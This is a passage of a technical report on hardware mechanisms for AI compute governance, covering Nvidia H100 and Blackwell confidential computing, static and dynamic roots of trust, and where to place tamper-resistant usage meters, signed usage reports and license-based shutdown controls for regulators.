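The team also found six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the main command channel between the driver and the GSP, they decoded 1,588 types of command using Nvidia's software development kit. Encryption covered the contents of commands and replies, but the host could read the queue metadata around them, including sequence numbers, message lengths and the pointers that mark which message comes next.

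An attacker who controls only the host could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity and sometimes to infer the type of a command. The attacker might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers, though the researchers don't report doing this. They also found smaller leaks. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing could reveal their size. The signal to the driver that the GPU has finished erasing memory had no protection. The researchers couldn't determine how well the route for customers' own computing jobs was protected, because it runs through closed software. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

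These leaks are a bigger concern for the hospital than for a regulator, because the nonce and the reporting schedule would reveal to the regulator whether a host had dropped or repeated requests for a signed usage report.

### Why this boundary does not fit a usage report

According to Nertney, the H100's main goals are to keep the host from reading or altering the code and data in the customer's virtual machine. When usage is reported, however, the customer may be the one with a motive to cheat, and the H100's trust boundary includes the customer's virtual machine and driver.

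An AI developer that owns its data center controls both the host outside the trust boundary and the virtual machine inside it, so encrypting the traffic between them only protects the developer's data from the developer. For a regulator, the GPU is the only part of the server that the developer doesn't directly control.

Session encryption can't prove to an outsider what the GPU reported. When a session begins, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 *session keys* from it for the various routes. The same key that checks a message can also produce one. If a message passes the check and the driver didn't write it, the driver knows it came from the GPU, but an outsider can't rule out that the driver wrote it. For example, if the GPU sent "900 units" under a session key, the driver could decrypt the message, replace it with "300 units" and protect the new version with the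 same key. Even a regulator with a copy of the key couldn't tell which version came from the GPU. A usage report therefore needs a signature from a private key that never leaves the chip, which is how the attestation key is meant to work.

If the developer rents its GPUs, the effect of confidential mode depends on whom the regulator is inspecting. When that is the developer, confidential mode removes many of the readings the cloud company could otherwise provide. It disables the GPU's performance counters, and Nertney writes that it limits the board management controller to basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode is more useful if the regulator is inspecting the cloud company and the customers are independent, because it then protects possible sources of evidence from the company under inspection. Even so, the cloud company decides which GPUs run in confidential mode.

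The host can switch an H100 between normal and confidential mode by changing a setting and resetting the GPU. The attestation report records the current mode, so an operator can't pass off a chip in normal mode as a confidential one. But the operator could produce a valid report at noon, reset the chip to run undeclared work in normal mode, and reset it again in time for an evening report. As publicly described, the attestation records contain nothing that would reveal the time spent in normal mode. A usage total that survived resets would reveal it, but the H100 erases its memory and session secrets at each reset, so the total would need separate storage.

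Gu et al. and Nertney also list attacks that the H100's confidential mode isn't designed to prevent. One is denial of service, since a cloud company can always disconnect a customer's GPU. This matters little for governance if the regulator treats missing reports as possible violations and shutdown controls deny by default. Sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring, are a more serious exclusion because the operator may own the chip. Nvidia doesn't encrypt the memory inside the GPU package, for example, because common probing tools can't reach it.

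### The case for reusing the technology

The fused key, the boot chain and the signed report could still be useful to a regulator, because someone who controls only the customer's virtual machine can't forge them. Nvidia could add a usage total to the plain-text part of the attestation report, next to the driver version, and the chip would sign it with the attestation key. If the GPU's firmware read the total from a reliable counter, the regulator would not have to trust the virtual machine, the driver or the session keys. The regulator would verify the report with the certificates and checks that cloud customers use now.

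Such a change might reach chips already in data centers. The GSP's firmware normally comes with driver releases, so Nvidia can update it without touching the hardware. If an operator put off the update, its next attestation report would reveal the delay, because it would contain the old firmware's measurements. The change depends on the H100 having a good enough counter, and nobody outside Nvidia can try the change, because the chip won't run firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. Nvidia also describes the attestation report as a feature of confidential mode, so a usage scheme would have to extend it to normal mode or require operators to keep their chips in confidential mode.

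Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues for reusing much more of the technology. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and gives the author's own views. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is an isolated area such as a confidential virtual machine, and Gloria Z proposes opening its contents to audit. A company would publish the software for its virtual machine and let outsiders review it. The software would log each job, apply access rules and run safety filters. The host processor would then attest that the machine had started with exactly this software.

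Under this arrangement, the driver stays inside the trust boundary, but the company under inspection can no longer change it unnoticed, because modifying it would change the measurements. An auditor could confirm that the rules were in force without seeing anyone's data. Gloria Z sees this as an answer to the fear that AI safety rules require mass surveillance.

The argument also rests on commercial demand. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have built private AI services on confidential virtual machines. A user's app checks the service's attestation before sending any data, and an auditor would run much the same check. Companies would therefore have their own reasons to pay for much of what a regulator needs.

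*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) measured a modest 4–8% loss in throughput for language models running on H100s in confidential mode. It also notes that users of Intel's confidential virtual machines have to trust the virtual machine's entire operating system and the services that run with it. That is a far larger TCB than firmware that reads a counter.

One risk Gloria Z describes in the post is that the measurements don't cover everything that affects the software's behavior. If a configuration file or start-up option can turn off the logging and isn't measured, the attestation will look correct while the logs stay empty. The post cites an audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits that heavily emphasized such gaps.

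Attesting one virtual machine also gives the auditor no information about the others on the same server. The hypervisor could start a second one without any monitoring, and the first would have no way to detect it. To show that even a small share of hidden work could matter, Gloria Z imagines a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden share would perform 10^17 operations per second and in about 116 days would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. These rounded figures can't predict a real case, but they show why an auditor would need a tight limit on unexplained work across every chip as well as proof that some of the work was honest.

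The adversary also changes, from a cloud company that cuts corners to a much stronger opponent, a state that wants to train a model in secret, has the chips in its own buildings and may have influence over the manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks such a state could extract keys relatively easily by tapping the wiring. Anyone who can issue certificates for device keys could also produce valid reports without owning a chip. Companies gain little by defending a commercial service against such opponents, so market demand may not produce the security a treaty needs.

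Gloria Z concludes that the security flaws are numerous but fixable through years of testing and more open hardware designs. The post describes two big unsolved problems, which are the lack of a settled design for limiting undeclared computing and the reliance on manufacturers for chip keys. The claim that the flaws are fixable is a forecast, and so far AMD's and Intel's protections have been repeatedly broken and then patched. A regulator could accept that cycle for a rule that relies on several kinds of evidence, but relying on attestation alone would be risky.

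### Newer chips and other makers

Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt more traffic than the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. In the available multi-GPU mode, Hopper GPUs exchange data without encryption over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight Blackwell B200s and found that confidential mode encrypted NVLink as well. It slowed well-configured language model services by about 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and their study measured speed but did not test security.

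A large training run on Blackwell could therefore be confidential throughout. This would protect the developer's secrets but wouldn't make its usage any easier to check. The B200's confidential mode restricts detailed profiling and precise timers so that they can't leak information. But the mode didn't raise energy use, so a power meter outside the server could still provide a rough check on usage.

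Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, a job that the FSP does on Hopper, so an auditor would have to map the boot chain again for Blackwell. They also describe a planned feature called Trusted I/O, which would let an approved GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. At present, the driver has to encrypt data and put it in a shared area for the GPU to collect. Linux gained its first support for Trusted I/O in February 2026, but Nvidia's driver still used the shared area on both Hopper and Blackwell. Trusted I/O would remove some of the exposed metadata that Gu and colleagues found, but it would tie the GPU even more closely to the customer's virtual machine, and the company under inspection would still be inside the trust boundary.

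Much less is public about where this boundary lies on other makers' accelerators. AMD appears in this work mainly as a maker of host processors, and its version of Trusted I/O covers the processor's side of the connection. According to Gloria Z, Google mentions protected enclaves on its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centers, when describing its private AI service. That mention doesn't establish which firmware can use a TPU's keys or whether the customer's software is inside the boundary, and a regulator would need to know both before relying on a TPU's attestation.

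## Choosing between a static and a dynamic root of trust

An attestation report from an H100 describes what the chip loaded at its last reset. If an operator resets the chip on 1 March and leaves it running, a report signed on 29 March still describes the code loaded on 1 March. The nonce shows only that the signature is new.

Some machines can take fresh measurements without restarting. Documentation posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML) calls this a *dynamic launch* and distinguishes it from the *static launch* at start-up. The two leave different code inside the trust boundary and give an operator different chances to avoid a measurement, which matters a great deal when the operator is the party under inspection.

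### The static chain

Many servers store their measurements in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip that also signs reports. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of the TPM's measurement registers. It can only *extend* the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old value, hashes the pair and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

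H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a toy hash, which joins the old value and the measurement into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the approved measurements are 41 for the firmware, 17 for the boot loader (the program that loads the operating system) and 52 for the operating system. After the boot loader is measured, the register holds the remainder of 4117 divided by 97, which is 43.

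| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with an altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | None | 00 | None | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 43 | 23 | 49 |
| Operating system | 52 | 84 | 52 | 05 |

Altering one stage changes the final value from 84 to 05, even though the firmware and the operating system are unchanged. The final value also depends on the order of the stages. If the operating system came before the boot loader, the register would end at 57.

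Each stage measures the next before handing over control, so the altered boot loader can't prevent its own measurement. It could load an altered operating system and falsely report 52, but the register would still end at 05. With the toy hash, an attacker could then bring the register back to 84 by extending it with 69, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for a modern cryptographic hash.

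The final register value doesn't reveal what the machine loaded, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno et al., 2008) explains that this log needs no protection of its own. The verifier recalculates the value from the log and compares it with the one the TPM signed, and a false entry would make the two differ.

A static chain is vulnerable to flaws in its approved stages. Suppose an attacker takes over the genuine boot loader after the firmware has measured it as 17. The attacker can load an altered operating system but report the expected 52, so the register still ends at the correct value of 84. Every piece of code loaded since reset is therefore in the trusted computing base (TCB), because any of it could misreport the next stage. On a server, the TCB usually includes the whole operating system. It is smaller on an H100 because the chip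 measures only its own firmware and settings.

### A fresh start on a running processor

A dynamic launch is meant to shorten the list of components that must be trusted. *Attacking Intel® Trusted Execution Technology* (2009), a blog post by Joanna Rutkowska of Invisible Things Lab, describes the aim as getting the benefits of a restart without restarting. The processor should be able to load a clean operating system or hypervisor even if malicious code has infected the start-up firmware and the boot loader.

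AMD's version relies on a special processor instruction called SKINIT. McCune and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Software with the operating system's privileges places a block of code of up to 64 kilobytes in memory and runs SKINIT with the block's address.
2. The processor prevents other devices from accessing that memory directly. It also turns off debugging and *interrupts*, the signals that could return control to code that was already running.
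3. The processor makes the TPM reset a separate group of registers to zero.
4. The processor sends the block to the TPM, which hashes it and extends register 17 with the result.
5. The processor starts running the block.

Only the processor can trigger a reset of register 17 to zero, and it does so only as part of SKINIT. Restarting the machine sets the register to −1 instead, so a verifier can tell a SKINIT launch from a restart.

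In the toy example, let 99 stand for −1 and suppose the approved block has a measurement of 36. After a real launch, the register goes from 00 to 36, whatever the boot loader did earlier. Malicious software that skips the launch and extends the register with 36 itself would start from 99 and end with 42, the remainder when 9936 is divided by 97.

Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), uses the SENTER instruction. It adds a step in which the processor first checks and runs SINIT, a module signed by Intel, which then measures the software to be launched.

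The launch removes the old operating system, the boot loader and much of the start-up firmware from the TCB, but the processor, its *microcode* and the TPM remain. The processor and its microcode, the low-level code that implements complex instructions, have to carry out the launch instruction correctly. The TPM has to store and sign the measurements correctly. On Intel machines, the verifier also has to trust SINIT and the code that runs in *system management mode*, a highly privileged mode for tasks such as power management. The firmware installs the system management mode code at start-up, and that code stays in place during the launch.

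### How small the launched code can be

Flicker, a system McCune and colleagues built in 2008, used AMD's dynamic launch to run small pieces of sensitive code. It paused the operating system, ran the code in isolation, erased the code's traces and resumed the operating system. Flicker added as few as 250 lines to the software that the sensitive code had to trust. The researchers estimated that launching the Xen hypervisor instead would have added almost 50,000 lines, plus potentially millions more for the operating system that manages Xen.

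In one test, Flicker launched a program that checked whether malicious software had changed the operating system kernel. The whole request took 1.02 seconds, including 973 milliseconds for the TPM to sign the result. SKINIT took 15.4 milliseconds and hashing the kernel took 22. Running the check every 30 seconds had no measurable effect on another job on the same computer.

A second test is closer to a long AI workload. The researchers split a computation into slices and returned control to the operating system after each one. To resume, Flicker had to recover a secret key from the TPM, which took about 0.9 seconds. This delay took up 47% of each session when the slices contained one second of useful work, but 10% when they contained eight seconds. With the same delay, one-minute slices would reduce that share to about 1.5%.

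The percentages are a poor guide to current hardware, because most of the delay came from the TPM and the machines were from 2008. A more lasting problem is that Flicker suspends the operating system during each session, so a server with eight accelerators would stop sending them new work until the session ended.

The software that developers want to launch is also often much larger than Flicker. Philipson and Smith (2026), in *[PATCH v16 00/38] x86*, proposed adding dynamic launch directly to Linux, where it would launch an entire kernel. This sixteenth version of their proposal, posted in May 2026, supported only Intel's TXT, with AMD's equivalent to follow.

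The accompanying documentation, by Smith and Philipson (2026), in *[PATCH v16 15/38] Documentation/security*, advises developers to remove every driver and feature they don't need, because all of this code would be in the TCB. It also warns that the launch's memory protection is temporary. If the launched system doesn't set up a replacement correctly, other devices in the server could write to its memory.

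Arm, whose processor designs appear in many phones and some servers, has its own specification for dynamic launch. It allows both hardware-backed and firmware-backed launches (Arm, 2023). In a firmware-backed launch, the firmware and whatever loaded it stay inside the trust boundary, so the launch removes less from the TCB. Trusted Firmware-A's *DRTM Proof of Concept* describes an open-source trial version that stores the launch measurements separately from those taken at start-up.

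### Flaws in the code left inside the boundary

Researchers have found serious flaws in several of the parts that a dynamic launch still depends on. In 2009, Invisible Things Lab announced a two-stage bypass of TXT. The first stage relied on a flaw in Intel's system software, and the second on a design decision in TXT. The full paper, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska's *Attacking Intel® Trusted Execution Technology*, links the bypass to system management mode. TXT removed the old operating system from the TCB but left the more privileged code that runs in this mode in place, and an attacker who controlled that code could interfere with the newly launched software.

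The next flaw was in SINIT, Intel's signed module. In *Attacking Intel TXT® via SINIT code execution hijacking*, Wojtczuk and Rutkowska (2011) exploited it to bypass TXT completely. Their attacker only needed to run code before the launch, which an operator can always do on its own server. Intel's signature did not prevent the attack because it only showed who had written the module.

Two processor flaws with 2019 catalog numbers again broke the protection of Intel's privileged code. They let attackers run their own code in system management mode and inside one of TXT's signed modules, according to *The 2020 Pwnie Winner For Most Under-Hyped Research* (2020), a page from the Pwnie Awards, an annual prize for security research. The flaws were in the processor, so they did not depend on which company wrote the machine's firmware.

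AMD's microcode also had a flaw. Google's security team reported that many AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on microcode updates (Openwall, 2025). Someone with administrator access to the host could load malicious microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors and use it to compromise a dynamic launch. Operators have that access to their own hosts, so they could have used the flaw to falsify a launch.

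Static chains have had similar problems. *A Bad Dream*, by Han, Shin and colleagues, describes two power-management attacks that let an attacker reset and forge measurement registers. One exploits a design flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification and affects the static chain. The other exploits a mistake in tboot, a widely used program for launching software with TXT.

These cases show that a line count like Flicker's 250 covers only part of what the verifier has to trust. The rest belongs to the processor and server makers, and a regulator may be unable to inspect it. The cases don't show that dynamic launches are less secure than static ones, and vendors fixed or worked on fixing the flaws.

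### A dynamic root on an accelerator

A dynamic launch on the host processor measures software on the host but not the accelerator's firmware, so a regulator that relies on a meter inside the accelerator still needs evidence from the accelerator itself. On the H100, the documented chain of trust is static and restarts at each reset.

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, created a dynamic root of trust on the A100, the main Nvidia data center GPU of the generation before the H100, using software alone. They relied on the time the GPU took to do a calculation. The method has these steps:

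1. A small verifying program runs on the host processor inside an *enclave*, an area that Intel's SGX feature isolates from the rest of the host's software. An outside party can check the enclave by attestation.
2. The verifying program sends the GPU a checking program and a set of random challenges.
3. The checking program calculates a checksum over its own code. It reads the code in an unpredictable order and is designed to keep the whole GPU busy.
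4. The verifying program calculates the expected checksum and measures how long the GPU took to respond.
5. If the answer is correct and on time, the two programs agree on a secret key. The checking program then hashes the code the user wants to run, and the verifying program compares the hash with the expected value. If it matches, the code runs.

An attacker who changed the checking program would have to do extra work to produce the right checksum, which would take time. The GPU has no idle capacity that could hide this work, at least if the checking program is already as fast as possible.

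An unusual advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a secret stored in the GPU, which an attacker might extract. But it can't identify a particular chip, because any A100 running at the same speed would pass. A regulator that wanted a report from one registered chip would still need a signing key.

Ivanov and colleagues also make assumptions that fit an outside attacker better than a dishonest operator. The verifier must know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and the GPU under test must be the fastest one available. If a server has several different GPUs, the researchers suggest checking them from fastest to slowest, but an operator could install a faster one without declaring it. Besides Intel's enclave, the TCB includes Nvidia's driver and the software that applications use to run code on the GPU, both of which the operator controls. The researchers suggest moving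 them into the enclave but leave that for future work.

The verifier also has to be close to the GPU. The average response took 494.1 milliseconds, and the researchers set the limit for an honest one at 496.4 milliseconds. Ordinary variation in network delays could exceed this 2.3-millisecond margin, so a distant regulator couldn't measure the response time directly.

The researchers tried three versions:

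| Version of the checking program | Time on the GPU | Use of the GPU's peak capacity | Time to calculate the expected answer on the AMD / Intel host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-modifying code | 0.49 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.13 s | 75% | 10.0 s / 47 s |
| With self-modifying code and an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The first version ran its main loop 100,000 times and the others 1,000 times, so the shorter time in the second row doesn't mean that self-modifying code made the program faster. Self-modifying code changes its own instructions during the calculation to catch an attacker who runs an altered checking program while keeping a clean copy in memory for the checksum.

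To test detection, Ivanov and colleagues added a single instruction that did nothing, and the average time rose to 497.7 milliseconds, over the limit. But they ran this test only on the first version, which lacks the defense against a hidden clean copy. The second version has the defense but leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity unused, which the researchers acknowledge makes inserted instructions harder to detect. They considered the third version too slow to be practical. SAGE therefore shows that a dynamic root on a GPU is technically possible, but no version combined the full defense with a practical checking time and a measured ability to detect tampering.

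The check didn't slow down the user's code once it was running, but the GPU had to repeat it before each new *kernel* (a program sent to the GPU). For a large matrix multiplication that took 215 million clock cycles, the check took 757 million, about 3.5 times as long. At 0.49 seconds each, 10,000 checks would take about 82 minutes. Combining many steps into one long-running kernel would reduce that time.

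On an accelerator, a reset could replace a dynamic launch for many purposes. The operator can reset a GPU without restarting the whole server, and the chip then measures its firmware again. The reset clears the GPU's memory, so the operator has to save the training job beforehand and reload it afterwards. A dynamic launch would also remove less code from the TCB on an accelerator than on a server, because the accelerator's static chain covers far less code.

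A built-in dynamic launch would be more useful if the accelerator had a large body of management firmware that auditors couldn't review. A regulator would want to know whether the launch stops every processor on the chip, whether fixed circuitry measures the new code, and whether anything other than the launch can clear the register that holds the measurement. If the existing firmware carried out the launch, it would stay in the trusted computing base.

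### Fresh measurements in usage reports

Suppose an operator resets its chips on 1 March and trains a model until 29 March. On 10 March, someone exploits a flaw in the approved firmware and changes how it reads the meter. A report on 29 March would still contain the approved measurements, because the chip took them before the change. A dynamic launch on 15 March would load a clean copy of the firmware and limit the false readings to five days, but only if the operator performed the launch.

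McCune and colleagues accepted this limitation in their assumptions. Their attacker can run SKINIT at any time, with any block of code, and can regain control of the machine between sessions. They didn't try to stop the attacker from refusing to run Flicker at all. These assumptions are reasonable for a user who wants to protect a password, because the user can withhold the password until the approved code is running. But a regulator wants to know about work that the operator may be doing elsewhere.

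An operator could launch approved code for an hour each day and run anything it liked for the other 23. Each launch would produce a valid attestation that the approved code had started, but the attestations wouldn't show whether anything else ran before or after it, or whether other chips were idle.

Surprise requests are of limited help in detecting undeclared work. A regulator could demand a launch at a random time and give the operator ten seconds to comply, but the operator could interrupt its undeclared work to do so. The launch clears the dynamic register and measures only the new code, so the undeclared program doesn't appear in the result. The launched code could look for traces of earlier work, as Flicker's test program looked for changes to the operating system, but the operator might erase those traces first.

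A static record can be better evidence of what ran earlier, because only a reset clears it. If the firmware records every program before loading it, the record covers the whole period since the reset, but the verifier has to trust the firmware for that whole period. A verifier could also ask for the static and dynamic registers in one signed report. The static register would show what the machine had recorded since start-up, and the dynamic register would show which code had most recently taken over.

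Neither register counts how much computation has been done, so a limit on cycles still needs a running total that software can't reduce. That total would also cover the gaps between launches. A dynamic launch could make the final reading more reliable by starting a clean copy of the code that reads and signs the total, but it couldn't repair the total if compromised firmware had already been able to change it.

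### Why a control that the operator starts can't enforce a shutdown

When a mechanism reports usage, the regulator can treat a missing launch as a possible violation, but a shutdown control has to stop the chip even if the operator no longer cares about violations. If a license check runs only when the operator launches it, an operator without a license will skip it and keep using the accelerator.

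The check therefore has to be somewhere the operator can't avoid. One option is to put it in the boot sequence that must run after every reset, so that the accelerator can't start without the approved firmware, and that firmware won't enable the arithmetic circuits without a valid license. Another is a fixed circuit that keeps the accelerator off until it receives permission. Both rely on a property of static roots of trust, that every start passes through the same place.

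Putting the check on the host doesn't prevent unlicensed work. An operator could agree to launch a small approved hypervisor that controls all access to the accelerators and blocks unlicensed work, then later restart the server with ordinary software or move the accelerators to another server. Intel's TXT can apply a policy that specifies which software a launch may start, but the machine's owner sets that policy. To make the approved hypervisor compulsory, the accelerator would have to reject any host that couldn't prove it was running the hypervisor, which moves the essential check back onto the accelerator.

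A static gate acts only at reset, so an operator could start a chip under a valid license and avoid further checks by never resetting it. To prevent this, the chip needs a timer or a work counter that forces a new check while it is running.

### Combining a static gate with repeated launches

A hybrid could address this gap. The static gate would give the chip a limited allowance, such as 24 hours of work. When the allowance runs out, a fixed circuit would stop the chip unless a dynamic launch has measured approved code and that code has found a valid license. The operator would still choose when to perform the launch, but could not use the chip beyond the allowance without it.

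A dynamic launch can support a shutdown control if a part of the chip that the operator can't bypass makes the launch compulsory, so the argument against operator-invoked launches doesn't rule out every control that uses one. In such a design, the guarantee depends on the circuit that enforces the allowance, and the dynamic launch reduces the amount of code that can renew the allowance.

The hybrid is an improvement only if the long-running firmware can't renew the allowance by itself. If the fixed circuit relied on this firmware to report that a launch had taken place, an attacker who took over the firmware could report a launch that never happened, so the firmware would still be part of the TCB. The fixed circuit would have to read the result directly from the register that only a launch can reset.

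A launch every 24 hours also leaves up to 24 hours between checks. This may be acceptable for a license, because the allowance limits how much work the chip can do in that time. But the hybrid has the same weakness as voluntary launches when it is used to show that a chip ran only approved training code. An operator could run the approved code for a few seconds, renew the allowance and then load something else. The gate would have to be involved in every program load to support that claim.

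How much time a training run loses to launches depends on whether its chips pause together. A one-second launch each hour would take up about 0.03% of a single chip's time, but chips in a large training run often have to wait for one another at each step. If 10,000 chips each paused for one second at different times, the pauses would add up to 10,000 seconds, more than the 3,600 in an hour, and the job would hardly progress. If all the chips paused together, the run would lose about one second an hour, plus the time to stop and resume the work. An operator would therefore need to schedule launches across the whole cluster, and the gate would need a window of time in which to accept them.

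### Matching the root to the claim

On an accelerator, a static root is the better starting point for both usage reports and shutdown controls, because its chain is short enough that auditors might review it and the operator can't skip it. A dynamic launch is most useful on the host, where the static chain includes a whole operating system, or as an extra requirement that the accelerator enforces. Options marked "existing hardware" in the table below may still need new firmware from the chip's designer.

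| Claim | Adversary | Existing hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator loaded approved firmware at its last reset | Operator that controls the host but doesn't open the chip | Static chain with attestation, as on the H100 | Static chain that also records when the reset took place |
| Approved host software took control at the regulator's request | Operator or intruder that controls the old operating system, with the processor's flaws fixed | Dynamic launch on a supported Intel or AMD processor | Dynamic launch that also excludes or measures system management code |
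| The accelerator is running a fresh copy of approved firmware | Operator that controls the host | Reset the accelerator and request a new attestation | Dynamic launch carried out by fixed circuitry |
| The chip did at most N units of work in March | Operator that controls the host and chooses when to launch code | Static chain, if the chip has a suitable counter and can preserve its total | Protected total, with an optional dynamic launch for the code that reads it |
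| The chip ran only approved code in March | Operator that can load other programs between reports | Dynamic launches alone are not enough; look for a static record of every load or other evidence of the work done | Compulsory measurement of every program, in a record that survives resets |
| The chip stops without a new license | Operator that ignores reporting duties but doesn't open the chip | License check in compulsory start-up firmware, if the chip can also force later checks | Static gate with a fixed timer or work counter; repeated dynamic launches if they remove code from the TCB |
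| Any of these claims | State that can alter circuits or extract keys | Neither root is enough | Either root, combined with physical protection and inspection |

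## Placing the meter for usage reports

To show that a chip did at most N units of work in March, a verifier needs a running total that the operator can't reduce. How much the verifier can rely on that total depends on where the designer puts the *usage meter* (the circuit or code that counts the work) and where the chip signs the result.

A meter could count clock cycles, which is simple but includes cycles that the chip spends waiting for data. Counting arithmetic operations is closer to the measure that the EU AI Act uses for its thresholds, but it requires a much larger counter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the H100's peak speed as 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. At that speed, a 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would return to zero after about 2.6 hours, and a verifier that read it once a day couldn't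 tell how many times it had reset. A 96-bit counter would last for more than a million years.

### From the counter to the verifier

Suppose a chip did 900 units of work in March. On an ordinary server, the figure would reach the regulator in five steps:

1. A hardware counter on the chip holds the figure.
2. Firmware on one of the chip's control processors reads the counter.
3. The driver on the host requests the reading from the firmware.
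4. A monitoring agent gets the figure from the driver and adds the date and the server's name.
5. The operator's reporting server collects figures from all the agents and sends them to the regulator.

A signature protects a figure only after the figure is signed. The table shows which components could change 900 to 300 while the regulator still receives a valid signature.

| Where the signing happens | Components that could falsify the figure |
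|---|---|
| Reporting server | Counter, firmware, driver, host operating system, monitoring agent, reporting server |
| Monitoring agent | Counter, firmware, driver, host operating system, monitoring agent |
| Driver | Counter, firmware, driver, host operating system |
| Control firmware | Counter, firmware |
| Circuit beside the counter | Counter, signing circuit |

Signing a usage report late puts every earlier step in the trusted computing base (TCB). It also puts the signing key on a machine that the operator administers, so the operator could bypass the counter and sign any figure. If a circuit beside the counter signs the report instead, the driver, the agent and the reporting server can only delay or lose it.

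A fixed signing circuit can't be repaired after manufacture, so a designer might prefer a small control processor with updatable firmware. Any firmware that can write to the counter or use the key then stays in the TCB, even if its main job is unrelated to metering. This is a good reason to give the meter its own processor.

### A minimal report

A usage report needs only seven fields.

| Field | Contents | What goes wrong without it |
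|---|---|---|
| Device identity | An identifier tied to the chip's own key | An idle chip could answer for a busy one |
| Count | The running total, which never falls | Work between reports could disappear |
| Interval | The two requests between which the work took place | The verifier couldn't assign the work to a period |
| Sequence number | A number that rises by one with each report | Missing reports, or two devices using one key, would be harder to notice |
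| Nonce | The random number from the verifier's latest request | The operator could send an old report again |
| Firmware version | A hash of the code that read the counter | The verifier might accept a reading from code with a known flaw |
| Signature | A value calculated over all the other fields | Anyone on the route could change them |

The interval is measured between requests because the verifier can date them with its own clock. But the operator can still delay a request. Suppose the total is 5,000 when the regulator asks for it on 1 March, and the operator doesn't pass the request to the chip until 10 March, when the total is 5,300. If the total on 31 March is 5,900, the month's work will appear to be 600 units instead of 900.

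A deadline of about a minute for each answer would prevent this. The regulator could also use February's closing total as March's opening total, so that a delay would only move 300 units from March into February.

The reports would be tiny, at about 160 bytes each, with 16 bytes for the identity, 12 for the count and typical sizes for the rest. 100,000 chips would therefore send about 16 megabytes per round. If the regulator collected reports every hour, it could learn when a developer began a large training run, and enforcing a monthly limit doesn't require readings that often.

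### Four places to measure

**Existing performance counters** are the cheapest starting point because they are already on the chip. Ansari suggests adapting them for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate and using better-protected designs for international verification. Someone would still have to stop firmware from resetting or pausing them. The H100's confidential mode also turns off its performance counters, so Nvidia would have to separate the meter from the readings hidden for privacy.

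**A guarantee processor**, the separate auditable processor that Petrie and Aarne propose, could go on the accelerator's die or elsewhere on the board. Putting it on the die makes its connections to the accelerator harder to alter. It also makes it harder for an attacker to divert chips from the factory before the processor is added. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should ideally have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 main processing units. To guard against back doors, its makers could publish the design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

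Building the meter into the die would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. Ansari cites a different estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for wide deployment.

A plug-in board could be available sooner and read the accelerator's memory directly. But those readings would pass through other components, and a sophisticated operator might be able to fake them.

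**An interlock** is a component that all data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The network card is a promising place for one because companies other than the chip designer can replace it. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards in racks of Nvidia GPUs.

**Sensors outside the chip** need no help from its designer. Data centers already have electricity meters, and falsifying their readings generally takes physical tampering. However, these meters have limited precision. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the load of a 100-megawatt data center, so a meter at the site entrance could easily miss a run of that size.

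Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari reports that classifiers combining power with network and processor readings have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. *Network taps*, which copy the traffic on a cable, offer more detail but produce far more data.

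| Placement | Data it can reach | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power on one chip | Counters, any firmware that can change them, signing code and key | Counters exist, but they lack protection against the operator |
| Guarantee processor on the die or board | Counters, instructions or memory, depending on its connections | Guarantee processor, its firmware and key, and the source of its readings | Several years for the die; possibly sooner for a plug-in board |
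| Interlock in the network card | Traffic through the card, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Interlock, its firmware and key, the source of the local count, and barriers that close other routes | Two to four years if it fits easily into existing systems, by Petrie and Aarne's 2025 estimate |
| Power meters and network taps | Electricity use, or traffic on particular cables | Sensors, cabling, physical monitoring and the method of interpretation | Coarse power metering is available now; taps that rival states could both accept need more development |

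### Why an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box

Petrie and Aarne propose a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG), which combines a guarantee processor with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the most robust version of the design, the guarantee processor works through an interlock.

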